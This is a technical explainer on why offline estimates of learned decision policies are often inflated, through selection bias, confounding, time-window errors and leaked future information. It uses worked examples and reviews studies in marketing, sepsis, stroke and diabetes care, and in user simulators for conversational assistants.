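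Suppose t₀ is 0.99 and the maximum t is 1. The fitted line explains 96 per cent of the variation in outcomes. It rises over the whole range, so the optimiser chooses t = 1, where the line predicts 0.995 but the true outcome is 0. The whole predicted benefit is therefore false, even though the model fits well and the treatment was random. Splitting the sample does not correct the prediction, because each half gives the same line.

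A flexible model family that contains the true model can fail in a similar way. Such models need regularisation, a penalty that pulls estimates towards a default when data are scarce. Bastani and colleagues use a ridge regression to show that the resulting bias can be small across the logged data but large for the actions an optimised policy selects. Shrinking estimates towards a sensible default reduces the optimizer's curse, as described above, but a default that is too favourable for rare actions makes it worse.

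Bastani and colleagues simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities to raise their employment. They matched the simulation to a published study but designed it so that no assignment rule could beat a random one. The published study's method still produced estimated gains of around 60 per cent, and a version with bootstrapping also gave substantial and stable gains. Studies of real refugee data had reported gains of 22 to 75 per cent, and those gains could still be real. When Bastani and colleagues shared their critique, the designers of one matching algorithm developed estimates that don't rely on an outcome model, and these supported a gain.

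The practice is common in at least one field. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that optimised a decision with an estimated model and reported the improvement. In 53 of them, the reported improvement was a model's prediction, and in 35 the same model produced and evaluated the policy. Only four trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data. The most common defence, given in 25 papers, was the model's predictive accuracy. The 55 papers are not a complete count, because a language model did the first screening from titles and abstracts.

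Confounding survives splitting for the same reason: if staff gave the new letter mainly to loyal customers, they did so in both samples.

### Cross-fitting and bagging

Cross-fitting uses every record for both learning and evaluation, whereas a single split uses each record for only one of them. The analyst divides the data into, say, five folds, learns a policy from four and evaluates it on the fifth, then repeats this with each fold held out in turn and averages the results. No record is used to evaluate a policy it helped to choose.

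The bias depends heavily on what the analyst refits in each round. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tests this for one-off decisions about whom to treat under a budget. Li uses the doubly robust estimator, which corrects a model's predictions using its errors on logged outcomes, weighted as in importance sampling. In one version, Li chose the policy on the full data and cross-fitted only the outcome model. Across eight simulated settings with known true effects, this made the upward bias 16 to 36 per cent larger than with no cross-fitting.

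A single customer shows how this can happen. Suppose a woman had a one-half probability of being sent the letter, received it, and happened to spend $10 more than expected, and the policy selects her partly for that reason. If the model has fitted her purchase exactly, it predicts the extra $10 and leaves no error to correct, so her extra spending adds $10 to the estimate for her. If the model is fitted without her, but her data is still used to choose the policy, the model predicts the ordinary amount and leaves an error of $10. The estimator divides this error by the one-half probability, so her extra spending now adds $20.

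Relearning the policy in each round, so that a customer's own purchase has no part in deciding whether to select her, reduced the bias by 58 to 92 per cent. The estimate is then the average value of policies learned from part of the data, whereas the firm would probably deploy one learned from all of it. In the two settings where Li also compared the estimates with the value of that full-data policy, relearning still removed 89 and 69 per cent of the error. The preprint's evidence is fairly narrow, since seven of the eight settings use the same people's characteristics with different simulated outcomes. There was no material upward bias on three data sets from randomised trials.

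Bagging is another way to keep a person's outcome out of the decision about that person. Portugaly and Pfeiffer (2018), in *Unbiased Estimation of the Value of an Optimized Policy*, draw many samples of N records with replacement from a randomised trial of N people, and learn a policy from each sample. Each person is missing from about 37 per cent of the samples, and only the policies learned without that person vote on whether to treat them.

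The vote is then independent of the treatment the person actually received. Portugaly and Pfeiffer prove that this independence makes an importance-sampling or doubly robust estimate of the gain unbiased. The estimation error for each treated person is a product of two factors, one determined by the vote and the other by the random assignment. The second factor averages zero and is independent of the first, so the product averages zero too. In simulations with a housing data set and artificial treatment effects, the estimates closely followed the true effects for all the learning methods they tried.

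The proof requires known treatment probabilities, which a trial provides but most logs don't. The estimate also uses only votes from models fitted without the person being evaluated, while a deployed policy would use all the votes. If the analyst evaluates the policy by simulation in a transition model, neither bagging nor cross-fitting will remove an error in the model's form.

### The cost of dividing a small data set

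Fully separating the choice of a policy from its evaluation takes more than two samples. Bastani and colleagues count four for model-based evaluation: one to fit the model used for optimisation, one to optimise the policy, one to fit the evaluation model and one to evaluate the policy. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Policy-Dependent Optimization Response* (2022) also arrives at four folds for a related problem, but predicts that the procedure will perform poorly in finite samples.

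With 160 customers on the new letter, the standard error of the retention rate is 2.4 points. If the analyst has to estimate that rate from a quarter of them, the standard error rises to 4.7 points, and the average excess from convexity rises from between 2 and 3 per cent to 11 per cent. Splitting the data removes the bias from selection here, but the smaller sample increases the bias from convexity and makes the estimate noisier.

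Mannor and colleagues describe a trade-off in splitting the data, since more calibration data gives a better policy and more validation data gives a narrower confidence interval. They suggest choosing the proportions empirically. This is harder when data are scarce throughout. *Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (2021) cites a proof that a single hold-out set and the usual forms of cross-validation can all work badly for learning policies when there are many unknown quantities and little data on each. A transition table with thousands of state-action pairs, most of them rare, meets these conditions.

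Some methods avoid a fixed split by calculating the expected optimism and subtracting it. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) does this when the analyst fits a decision rule and estimates its performance on the same sample. Such corrections use all the data, but Bastani and colleagues note that they have to suit the optimisation method and assume unbiased predictions for the untried actions. They don't correct errors caused by a wrong functional form.

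*Cramming Contextual Bandits for On-policy Statistical Evaluation* (2024) uses nearly all the data for both learning and evaluation by processing them in batches. In simulations, its advantage in policy quality was greater over a 60–40 split than over an 80–20 split, because the 60–40 split left less data for learning, but its advantage in standard error was smaller. The estimates were slightly too low because they were for the policy before the last batch.

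The analyst can also keep one split and search for a policy whose gain the held-out data can confirm, as in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025). The search may use the characteristics of people in the test sample but not their outcomes, so the later evaluation remains valid.

### Choosing models, settings and finalists

Besides the policy, an analyst usually chooses the definition of the states, the type of regression, the size of a network and the length of training. An analyst who tries 20 versions and reports the largest estimated gain is again taking the maximum of noisy estimates. If the 20 errors were independent and the versions equally good, the reported gain would be too high by 1.87 standard errors on average. The versions usually share data, which makes the bias smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

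The validation sample protects against this only if the analyst makes all these choices without it. An analyst who sees a disappointing validation result, redefines the states and tries again has begun to optimise on the validation sample. The same happens if the analyst validates ten candidate policies and reports the highest score. A third sample, used once, would give an estimate for the selected policy that is free of this selection bias.

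*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that a learning algorithm's own value estimates can be misleading when used to choose a policy. These estimates were too high on every task. On simulated humanoid control, they made the D4PG algorithm appear to produce the best policy when it actually produced the worst. Two other algorithms, which try to stay close to the behaviour policy, were less of a problem, perhaps because the data contain more information about policies similar to the one that produced them.

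Evaluating the candidates separately after training helps but is far from reliable. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (2021) describes the straightforward rule of estimating every candidate's value offline and picking the highest. Li tested this rule with a single log shared by all candidates. With three candidates, model-based predictions identified the best one in 66 to 68 per cent of cases and importance sampling in 57 to 61 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. With a more competitive set of up to seven, both methods were right only about a third of the time, compared with 15 per cent for guessing. Importance sampling also tended to select whichever candidate was easiest to evaluate, up to 2.8 times as often as that candidate was actually the best.

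If the firm can try a few policies in practice, the offline estimates only have to produce a good shortlist. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) finds that the best way to choose the shortlist depends on how many policies the firm can test. If it can test only a few, choosing them at random could be competitive with the other methods.

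## When logged actions reflect hidden differences

Testing a model on fresh records won't reveal an error that all the records share. Such errors often come from how people chose the logged actions. Doctors give a treatment to patients they think can tolerate it, and firms send catalogues to customers they expect to buy. If the log omits something they considered, the model's estimate of an action's effect will include the effect of existing differences between the people who received it and those who didn't, a problem statisticians call confounding.

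### A treatment that does nothing

In the medical version of the earlier example, patients replace customers. Each active patient's condition is redrawn at random every period, with equal chances of being mild or severe. Mild patients stay active with probability 0.98 and severe ones with probability 0.82. Overall, 90 per cent stay active, so an active patient is again worth 6.90 at γ = 0.95. The treatment has no effect on anyone.

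The clinicians can see how ill each patient is, and they treat 80 per cent of mild cases and 20 per cent of severe ones. The log contains the treatment and the outcome but not the severity. Of 1,000 active patients, the numbers are on average:

| | Mild | Severe | Stay active | Estimated probability of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 400 | 100 | 392 + 82 = 474 | 0.948 |
| Untreated | 100 | 400 | 98 + 328 = 426 | 0.852 |

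An analyst who counts transitions will estimate a staying probability of 0.948 under treatment. The policy "always treat" then has an estimated value of 1 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.948) = 10.06, which is 46 per cent better than current practice, although the true gain is zero.

The counts are correct, but they answer a different question from the one the analyst is asking. Writing u for the severity, the log gives

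P(s′|s,a) = Σᵤ P(s′|s,a,u) P(u|s,a),

where the last factor is the share of each severity among patients who received action a. A policy that imposes the action on everybody would produce

P(s′|s,do(a)) = Σᵤ P(s′|s,a,u) P(u|s),

where "do" marks an action imposed regardless of u. The two formulas differ only in their weights. Treated patients in the log are 80 per cent mild, while the patients whom "always treat" would cover are 50 per cent mild. The two agree if severity has no influence on who gets treated, or none on what happens next. If the log recorded severity, the analyst could estimate 0.98 and 0.82 separately and average them half and half, which gives the correct 0.90 with or without treatment.

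How large the false gain is depends on how strongly the clinicians' choices follow severity:

| Mild cases treated | Severe cases treated | Estimated staying probability if treated | Apparent gain from always treating | Apparent gain from never treating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.900 | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.916 | 12% | −9% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.948 | 46% | −24% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.964 | 72% | −30% |
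| 20% | 80% | 0.852 | −24% | 46% |

The last row shows the case more familiar in medicine, where the sickest patients get the most treatment and the treatment therefore looks harmful. An analyst who searches for the best policy will then find "never treat", which also appears 46 per cent better than current practice. Confounding in either direction can therefore produce a false gain.

Simulating the clinicians' own policy would not reveal the problem. The clinicians treat half of all active patients, so the model's average staying probability under their policy is 0.5 × 0.948 + 0.5 × 0.852 = 0.90, and the simulated value equals the logged value of 6.90.

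### More data, same answer

With 10,000 active periods, half of them treated, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the staying probability under treatment runs from about 0.942 to 0.954. A longer log would narrow the interval around the same wrong number, and both halves of a split log would yield the same estimate. FQE and importance sampling would also return 10.06, because they use the same treated patients and have no more information about severity than the transition model.

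Linial, Tennenholtz and Shalit (2024), in *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators*, give an example in which unlimited data leads to the worse of two actions. A hidden factor z is 1 two-thirds of the time and 0 otherwise. The chance of a reward is:

| | z = 1 | z = 0 | Average if imposed on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 5/12 |
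| Action B | 1/3 | 1/6 | 5/18 |

Action A is better whatever z is. But the behaviour policy takes B when z is 1 and A when z is 0, so in the log B succeeds a third of the time and A only a quarter. An analyst who can't see z will recommend B for everyone, expecting to raise the average success rate by 9 per cent, from 11/36 to 12/36, when always taking B would actually lower it by 9 per cent, to 10/36.

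A missing variable does not always have this effect. Linial and colleagues separate confounding from partial observability, where whoever chose the actions saw only the same incomplete record. If the clinicians in the treatment example couldn't see severity either, they would treat mild and severe cases equally often, and the count would give 0.90. Asking the people who made the logged decisions what they looked at can help distinguish the two cases.

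Linial and colleagues measured the damage on a harder task, using logs from a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah. They deleted one variable that the robot's controller had acted on, then trained policies with several methods, including MOPO, which optimises a policy in a transition model fitted to the log. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert one 100, MOPO scored 52.7 when the deleted variable was a weak confounder and 2.9 when it was a strong one. TD3-BC, which learns from the log without a transition model, fell only from 91.4 to 74.3. MOPO also did worse with more and better data in this experiment. With the strong confounder deleted, it scored 29.4 on a log half the size that contained no expert trajectories, compared with 2.9 on the larger log.

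These scores come from running the policies in the true environment, so they show that the policies are poor, not that their estimated gains are inflated. Part of the loss also arises because the policy has to act without seeing the hidden variable. Linial and colleagues found some evidence that this doesn't explain the whole loss. They trained another method in a simulator with the same variables hidden, where confounding is impossible, and found that different variables mattered most. Hiding the height of the robot's front tip badly hurt learning from the log, while hiding the robot's forward speed hurt learning in the simulator.

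An analyst can detect this error with a small amount of randomised data, but not with a log alone, however large. If the hospital treated about 200 active patients regardless of severity and followed them for one period, it would have an 80 per cent chance of rejecting the model's 0.948. Without an experiment, the analyst can at best assume a limit on the hidden factor's strength and compute bounds on the gain.

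### Lopsided actions with nothing hidden

A model can also get the effect of an action backwards even when the log omits nothing. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023) describe a ball moving across a plane while a controller tries to keep it at a height of 62.5. A push of size *a* raises the height *y* by *a*, plus some noise, and the controller pushes by about (62.5 − *y*)/15. Hard upward pushes therefore occur only when the ball is low, and the ball is usually still low afterwards.

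In this log, y is nearly equal to 62.5 − 15a, so the next height, y + a, is nearly equal to 62.5 − 14a. The two formulas for the next height fit the data about equally well, but pushing one unit harder raises the ball by 1 under the correct formula, y + a, and lowers it by 14 under the other. A neural network trained in the usual way learned a response with the wrong sign, though its error on the logged data was small.

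Chen and colleagues call this selection bias. The height is in the log, so there is no confounding of the kind in the treatment example, and more data can help as long as part of the push varies randomly, independent of the height. The effect of a push can be estimated only from that random part. Suppose it has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the ball's own random movement has a standard deviation of 2. A linear regression on n steps then estimates the effect with a standard error of 2/(0.05√n), so it takes 160,000 steps to bring the standard error down to 0.1. If the random part of the push had a standard deviation of 1, 400 steps would be enough.

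Chen and colleagues propose a remedy, GALILEO, that trains the model against an imagined opponent who picks the policy for which the model's predictions are least accurate. The opponent can't collect real data, so the method approximates its effect by giving extra weight to logged transitions that look unlike the model's simulated ones. Dann and colleagues set up a game with much the same structure in 2026.

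In nine artificial tasks similar to the ball, Chen and colleagues varied how much randomness the behaviour policy had. GALILEO got the direction of the response right in every task, but with the least randomness, almost all the other methods produced response curves that sloped the wrong way. The standard correction, which weights each record by the inverse of its action's probability, worked when there was more randomness but failed when the randomness was both small and rare. On three simulated robots, the ordinary fit had slightly lower error than GALILEO on its own training log but higher error on logs from other policies, and its error on those other logs grew as training went on.

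They also applied the method to a food-delivery platform that pays couriers allowances to work at busy times. Managers raise the allowance when couriers are scarce, so high allowances coincide with low supply in the log. The ordinary model predicted that raising allowances would reduce supply, and a policy optimised in it would have cancelled them all. GALILEO predicted an increase, and data from randomised trials supported its ranking of where allowances help most. The team then deployed a policy based on the model in six cities, where supply improved by between 0.14 and 1.63 percentage points over the existing policy.

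The deployment is good evidence that the model was useful, but it was compared with the managers' policy, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new fitting method. Reweighting also can't recover information missing from the log. If the managers raised allowances because they expected rain and the log didn't contain the forecast, the response could slope the wrong way for the same reason as in the treatment example, and GALILEO would have no information to correct it with. Distinguishing a correct response from a confounded one required the randomised data.

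Chen and colleagues also tested how well GALILEO's model estimates the value of policies it wasn't trained on. Across ten policies on each of three robot tasks, its average normalised error was 0.37, against 0.48 for the next best method and 0.54 for FQE. The comparison did not include an ordinary transition model, so part of the advantage could come from simply using a transition model. When the researchers optimised policies in the learned models over the usual 1,000-step rollouts, every model failed, because correcting for selection bias does not prevent errors from accumulating over long rollouts. With rollouts of 10 to 40 steps, GALILEO's policies reached 51 per cent of the best available performance on average, compared with 21 per cent for the ordinary model.

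### A gain in a stroke registry

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how an apparently significant gain can depend on how the analyst handles patients' prognosis. The study used data from 44,894 stroke patients at 20 Korean hospitals. The actions were six combinations of clot-preventing and cholesterol-lowering drugs, chosen once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The reward came mainly from the modified Rankin scale three months later, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. Scores were divided by 6, and lower disability earned a higher reward.

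Rhee trained policies on these records and evaluated them with FQE, without simulating a transition model. With a common type of reward, the estimated improvement over the physicians was +0.0069 (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for deterioration soon after admission raised the estimate to +0.0101 (p = 0.0002), which many readers would take as strong evidence that the policy was better.

Rhee then removed baseline prognosis from the reward. A model fitted to predict each patient's three-month score from information other than treatment explained 70 per cent of the variation. The new reward was the actual score minus the predicted score, so a bad outcome that was already likely no longer counted against the treatment. With early deterioration adjusted in the same way, the estimated improvement fell to +0.0025 (p = 0.291). In 35,744 patients with a one-year score, the same adjustment reduced the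 estimate from +0.0133 to −0.0004.

Rhee calls the problem reward-embedded confounding. Sicker patients receive more intensive treatment and have worse outcomes, so the raw score mixes how ill they were on arrival with what the treatment did. Rhee locates the error in the reward, whereas in the treatment example it is in a transition probability. Both errors come from using an average over the patients who received an action to estimate the effect of giving it.

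Subtracting a prediction based only on how ill patients were on arrival should not change the true gain. No policy can affect how ill patients were on arrival, so the subtraction should lower the value of every policy by the same amount. If one policy leads to an average score of 2.9 and another to 3.0, the difference is 0.1 both before and after subtracting a prediction of 3. A change in the estimated gain must therefore come from something other than a change in the true gain.

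Several things could explain the difference between the two estimates. FQE may have failed to separate prognosis from treatment, much as the neural network failed with the ball. The prognosis model used 743 features and the evaluation only 421, so the prediction may have contained information about severity that FQE lacked. Rhee trained a separate policy for each reward, so the two estimates are for different policies. The original reward also included terms for death and for good recovery, which the adjusted one dropped. The study doesn't separate these explanations. One intermediate version of the reward, which adjusted the three-month score but not early deterioration, gave a significantly negative estimate of −0.0065.

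The adjustment could also have removed some real benefit. Rhee estimates that it removes at most 27 per cent of a treatment effect. When only the three-month score is adjusted, correcting for this raises the estimate from +0.0033 to +0.0045, which is still small. But the appendix mentions dropping discharge disability scores and length of stay only from the 421 features used in the evaluation, not from the 743 used for prognosis. If they stayed in, the model may have subtracted effects of the treatment itself.

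The original claim is still poorly supported. A gain of 0.0101 corresponds to about 0.06 points on the Rankin scale, and Rhee takes one point as the smallest clinically important difference. The 15 evaluations behind the p-values use three repeated splits of the same patients, so they are not independent and the p-values are probably too small. A separate analysis found no significant reduction in repeat ischaemic strokes for any of the treatments it compared. The study is one author's preprint on one registry, and most of the recorded features hardly changed between the two decisions, so it provides little evidence about errors that build up over many periods. Still, it usefully shows that a reasonable change to the reward can make a significant gain disappear.

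### Why a high E-value gave no protection

Rhee also reports an E-value of 18.37 for the estimate of +0.0101. The E-value is a standard measure of how robust a finding is to hidden confounding. It gives the strength of association, as a risk ratio, that an unrecorded factor would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome to explain the whole effect. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1, it is

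E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

In the treatment example, 14.8 per cent of untreated patients and 5.2 per cent of treated patients are lost each period, so RR is 2.85 and E is 5.1. An unrecorded factor could therefore account for the whole apparent benefit if its associations with treatment and with loss were both about fivefold. Unequal associations can also be enough. In this example, severity multiplies the risk of loss by nine and is four times as common among untreated patients, which explains the whole apparent benefit.

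The E-value concerns only factors missing from the registry, and it rests on the assumption that the analysis has handled the recorded ones correctly. Baseline severity was recorded, so the E-value of 18.37 could not show whether the analysis had handled it correctly, even though a value that high seems to rule out any plausible hidden factor. Rhee gives this as the reason the check missed the problem, and it applies equally if FQE was at fault rather than the reward.

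Rhee's calculation is another reason to distrust the E-value. The estimate is a difference between two policy values, so there is no observed risk ratio. Rhee instead divided the estimate by its standard error and took the exponential, which gives about 9.4, and acknowledges that this is non-standard. An E-value calculated this way rises with statistical precision even if the estimated effect stays the same. The same gain of 0.0101 has an E-value of 18, 36 or 302, depending on whether one counts the evaluations as 3, 5 or 15 independent units. In the treatment example, where the treatment does nothing, lengthening the log would raise such an E-value without limit.

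### Checking covariate balance

Medical statisticians routinely check whether treated and untreated patients are comparable. The check starts from the propensity score, the probability that a patient with given recorded characteristics receives the treatment. The analyst weights each patient by one over the probability of the action they actually received. If the estimated probabilities are right, the weighted groups should have the same average age, blood pressure and so on. This is covariate balance. For a treatment A that is either given (1) or not (0), a characteristic S and an estimated score ê, the condition is

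E[1(A = 1) S / ê(S) − 1(A = 0) S / (1 − ê(S))] = 0,

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the log in the treatment example did record severity. The treated group has 400 mild and 100 severe patients, whose treatment probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2. Dividing each count by its probability gives 500 mild and 500 severe patients, and the same calculation for the untreated group also gives 500 of each. An analyst who wrongly gave everyone a probability of 0.5 would get 800 mild and 200 severe patients among the treated, and the reverse among the untreated, and could detect the mistake from this imbalance.

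The check is much weaker when severity is missing from the log. If the log contains only age, and age is unrelated to severity, then 0.5 is the correct probability for every recorded age. The groups balance perfectly on age, but the estimate of 0.948 is as wrong as before. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) describes balance as necessary but not sufficient for valid causal conclusions. It also calls balance a test for hidden confounding, but the argument relies on comparing the groups on all factors, including the one missing from the propensity model, and an analyst can't do that if the factor isn't in the log.

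Spear and colleagues applied the check to the dosing of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure in sepsis, a problem used in many studies of learned treatment policies. Each patient's record has up to 18 four-hour steps, with 25 possible combinations of doses at each step. To check balance after several steps, they compared patients who had received different sequences of doses, weighting each patient by one over the product of the probabilities of the doses received so far.

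These weights quickly become unmanageable. If every logged dose had a probability of 0.2, the weight would be 25 after two steps and nearly four trillion after 18. The number of possible sequences also grows, from 25 to 625 to 15,625 over the first three steps, so most sequences soon have few patients or none.

On held-out data, weighting made the groups more alike for about the first two steps, or eight hours, but they still did not meet the usual criterion for balance, a standardised difference below 0.25. This is weak evidence of imbalance because Spear and colleagues divided the difference by its standard error, while the usual version divides by the standard deviation of the characteristic. Even if the groups were perfectly balanced, sampling noise would make a difference divided by its standard error average about 0.8 in absolute value. Spear and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoff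 may not apply to their version.

Weighting improved balance for somewhat longer in simpler versions of the problem. With five levels of fluid as the only action, the improvement lasted about four steps, and it lasted all five when the records were also cut to five steps. The propensity model was also more accurate with fewer actions, so having more patients per sequence may not be the only reason for the improvement.

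Analysts often control large weights by clipping them at a maximum or by normalising them within each group. Spear and colleagues show that the apparent improvement in balance over the entire record under both methods is an artefact. With probabilities of 0.2 and a maximum weight of 1,000, every patient reaches the maximum by the fifth step. All weights are equal from then on, so the weighted comparison is the same as the unweighted one. Normalising has a similar effect once a sequence has only one patient, because a single weight divided by itself is 1, whatever the propensity model predicted. The standardised difference also tends to shrink as patients become scarce, because the standard error grows, and this can look like improving balance.

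Spear and colleagues conclude that either the sepsis studies have confounding or a poor propensity model, or existing balance measures don't work over long horizons. They can't tell from their results which of these is the case.

Checking balance is easier for an analyst who wants to fit a transition model. The model has to be right about only one step at a time, given the current state, so the analyst can check each step using only the probability of that step's action. If that probability is 0.2, the weight is 5 at every step. The check can usefully include recorded variables outside the model's state, such as the ward, the time of day or earlier test results. If one of these still differs between treated and untreated patients after weighting, the clinicians were acting on it or on something related to it. If it also helps predict the next state, it belongs in the model.

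## When the log misstates the state or the order of events

Before fitting a transition model, an analyst has to turn a stream of dated records into rows that each hold a state, an action and a next state. To do this, the analyst cuts time into windows, chooses which measurements make up the state, and decides where each episode begins and ends. Each step can create transitions that never happened, even if every record is correct and no hidden factor influenced the choice of action.

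### An action and its consequence in the same window

Suppose the catalogue firm keeps monthly records. Of 1,000 customers active on the 1st of the month, 100 leave before the next month begins, half of them before the 15th. The firm picks 500 customers at random for the new letter, which has no effect, and posts it on the 15th to those who haven't left. On average, 25 of the 500 have left by then, so 475 receive the letter, and 450 of these are still active at the end of the month.

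The monthly log therefore shows a retention rate of 450/475 = 94.7 per cent with the letter. The rate without it is 450/525 = 85.7 per cent, because the 25 early leavers count as customers who got no letter. Always sending the letter has an estimated value of 1 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.947) = 10.0, which is 45 per cent above the true 6.90. Picking the customers at random doesn't remove this error, which epidemiologists call immortal time bias, because a customer still had to stay until the 15th to count as mailed.

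A different error occurs when staff react to events within a window. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) looked for it in MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive-care records from a hospital in Massachusetts. Among 12,238 patients on continuous insulin, the paper identified high glucose readings that preceded an increase in insulin and low readings that preceded a cut. The median time from reading to insulin change was 14 minutes for high readings and 8 minutes for low ones.

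Researchers usually average such readings over fixed windows. The recommended practice is to take the state from the window before the action, so that it excludes readings taken after the action. But suppose the windows run from 8:00 to 12:00 and from 12:00 to 16:00. A patient's glucose is normal all morning and rises sharply at 13:00, and a nurse raises the insulin at 13:14. The resulting row has normal glucose as the state, more insulin as the action, and high glucose as the next state. A model fitted to many such rows will predict that insulin raises glucose, and a policy that withholds insulin will appear to prevent the spikes.

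This reversal happens whenever the reading and the reaction fall in the same window. Frost and colleagues found that more than 70 per cent of the pairs did, and that the share rose with the width of the windows. Such high shares are expected when staff react so quickly. Two events 14 minutes apart fall in the same one-hour window 77 per cent of the time, and the same four-hour window 94 per cent of the time.

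A simple check is to shift all the actions by one window and refit the model. In the mailing example, pairing each month's departures with the previous month's letter gives 90 per cent retention with or without the letter, so the gain disappears. A real effect that lasted less than a month would disappear too, so the check can show only that the gain depends on the order of events within a month, which the monthly log doesn't contain. The original dates can show whether the letter had an effect. In this example, 950 customers were still active on the 15th, half of them got the letter, and 450 from each half stayed.

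### Time steps in diabetes and sepsis

Frost and colleagues also measured how the windows affect an estimated gain, using an FDA-approved simulator of type 1 diabetes with 30 virtual patients. A trained controller stood in for the clinician and adjusted the insulin at random intervals of between 10 minutes and two hours. The researchers used three algorithms to train policies on four versions of the log of its decisions: the original, one interpolated to a decision every 10 minutes, one averaged over two-hour windows, and one averaged over four-hour windows. Then they ran each policy in the simulator.

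On the unprocessed log, the two algorithms that optimise long-term reward produced policies clearly better than the controller. With four-hour windows, all three algorithms produced policies worse than the controller, and up to 60 per cent worse than those from the unprocessed log. FQE did not reveal this, because on the windowed data it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved.

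Frost and colleagues trained and evaluated policies on the same data for every version of the log, and FQE was still reasonably accurate on the unprocessed and interpolated ones. Reusing the data could in principle explain some of the inflation, but probably not most of it. Most policies trained on the interpolated log failed to beat the controller, because they had learned to expect a chance to correct the dose every 10 minutes, yet FQE estimated their value fairly well. So unrealistic timing can damage a policy without inflating its estimated value, while the averaging did both.

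The simulation may exaggerate the problem because its decision times were random, while real clinicians act sooner in a crisis. It also did not test transition models, though a model fitted to the windowed rows would learn from the same false transitions. Resampling data to regular intervals is common. Of 50 medical studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 had done it, and 45 had evaluated their policies only on historical data.

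Most sepsis studies use four-hour steps. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays. The study took each action from the window after the state, trained policies at each step size with two versions of one algorithm, and evaluated them on test data at all four step sizes, which gave 32 combinations. Survival scored 100 and death 0. The clinicians' patients averaged 94.09, so no policy could improve on that by more than 5.91 points.

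The importance-sampling estimates for the selected policies ranged from 90.6 to 97.6, with no consistent pattern by step size. With the more stable version of the algorithm, the policy trained on two-hour steps scored 96.3 on one-hour test data and the one trained on eight-hour steps scored 93.3, but their confidence intervals overlapped widely. On four-hour test data, all four policies scored between 94.4 and 94.9. Sun and Tang favour steps of one or two hours, which is reasonable, but the evidence is weak.

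Some of the highest scores are the least reliable. One policy scored 96.9 with an effective sample size of 2.2, so the reweighted test stays were only about as informative as two equally weighted ones. Shorter steps make the scores even less reliable because they add decisions to each stay. Nobody knows how these policies would perform on real patients, so the study, unlike the diabetes simulator, can't show whether any step size inflates the estimates.

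An analyst can avoid fixed windows by starting a new row at each actual decision. If the next decision comes Δt time units later, the value of a state and action is the reward collected in between plus γ^Δt times the value of the next state. This setup is a semi-Markov decision process, which Frost and colleagues used for all their training. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* gives a formal way to make the same change to nearly any value-based offline method.

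### Information from the future

A state may also contain something that nobody knew at the time of the decision. Suppose each customer visits a shop once. Half want shoes and half want bags. The shop shows each customer one or the other at random, and customers buy only what they came for, so half the visits end in a sale. Some weeks later, staff fill in a field for each customer's main interest, based on what she browsed and bought elsewhere on the site after the visit.

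If the analyst includes this field in the state, displaying the matching product always led to a sale in the log. A policy that displays the product matching the field therefore has an estimated success rate of 100 per cent, double the current rate. But the field is still empty on the day of the visit, so no policy can succeed more than half the time.

In hospital data, a discharge diagnosis can leak information in the same way. *Text Knows What, Tables Know When*, which reconstructs patients' timelines from hospital records, warns that clinicians often organize notes for communication rather than chronologically, so a model that uses the notes directly can pick up information about later events. Data preparation can also cause leaks. If an analyst fills in a missing blood pressure by linear interpolation between the readings before and after it, the filled-in state contains information from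 the later reading.

The check is to rebuild every state using only the information available at the time of the decision, refit the model and compare the gains. A laboratory result becomes available when it reaches the clinician, which may be hours after the nurse drew the blood. In the shop example, the rebuilt states have no interest field and the gain falls to zero.

### Simulated users who know how the conversation ends

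Leaked information can also hide a real improvement. Developers increasingly test conversational assistants on simulated users, which are language models that write the user's side of the conversation. Such a simulator is a transition model whose next state includes the user's next message. Developers often want to simulate a particular kind of user, such as a frustrated one. In one common method, an annotator labels each logged conversation after reading all of it, and developers then train the simulator to write the user's messages given the label.

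*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an assistant that recommends one of two items. Customers buy the better item 80 per cent of the time and the worse one 20 per cent. The logged assistant recommended each equally often, so half the conversations are labelled "purchase". The simulator draws a label at this rate, then simulates a customer who behaves accordingly. A new assistant that always recommends the better item should sell 80 per cent of the time, but its simulated rate is still 50 per cent. An assistant that always recommends the worse item also scores 50 per cent, although its true rate is 20. It would therefore appear to improve on a real assistant that sells 40 per cent of the time.

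In general, the simulator's probability for a conversation differs from the true one by a factor made up of one ratio per turn, averaged over the labels that the conversation could receive. Each ratio is

P(label | conversation before the assistant's reply) / P(label | conversation including the reply),

with both probabilities taken under the logged assistant. For the better item and the label "purchase", it is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, which turns the true 80 per cent into 50. The ratio is 1 at every turn only if the assistant's replies have no bearing on the label.

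Tennenholtz and colleagues tested a simulated shopper with four assistants that were not in its training data. For each they recorded how often the user became frustrated:

| Assistant | Real users | Label "ends frustrated" | Average profile | Low-patience profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose expert | 13.4% | 77.4% | 14.8% | 38.6% |
| Empathetic listener | 8.1% | 78.0% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
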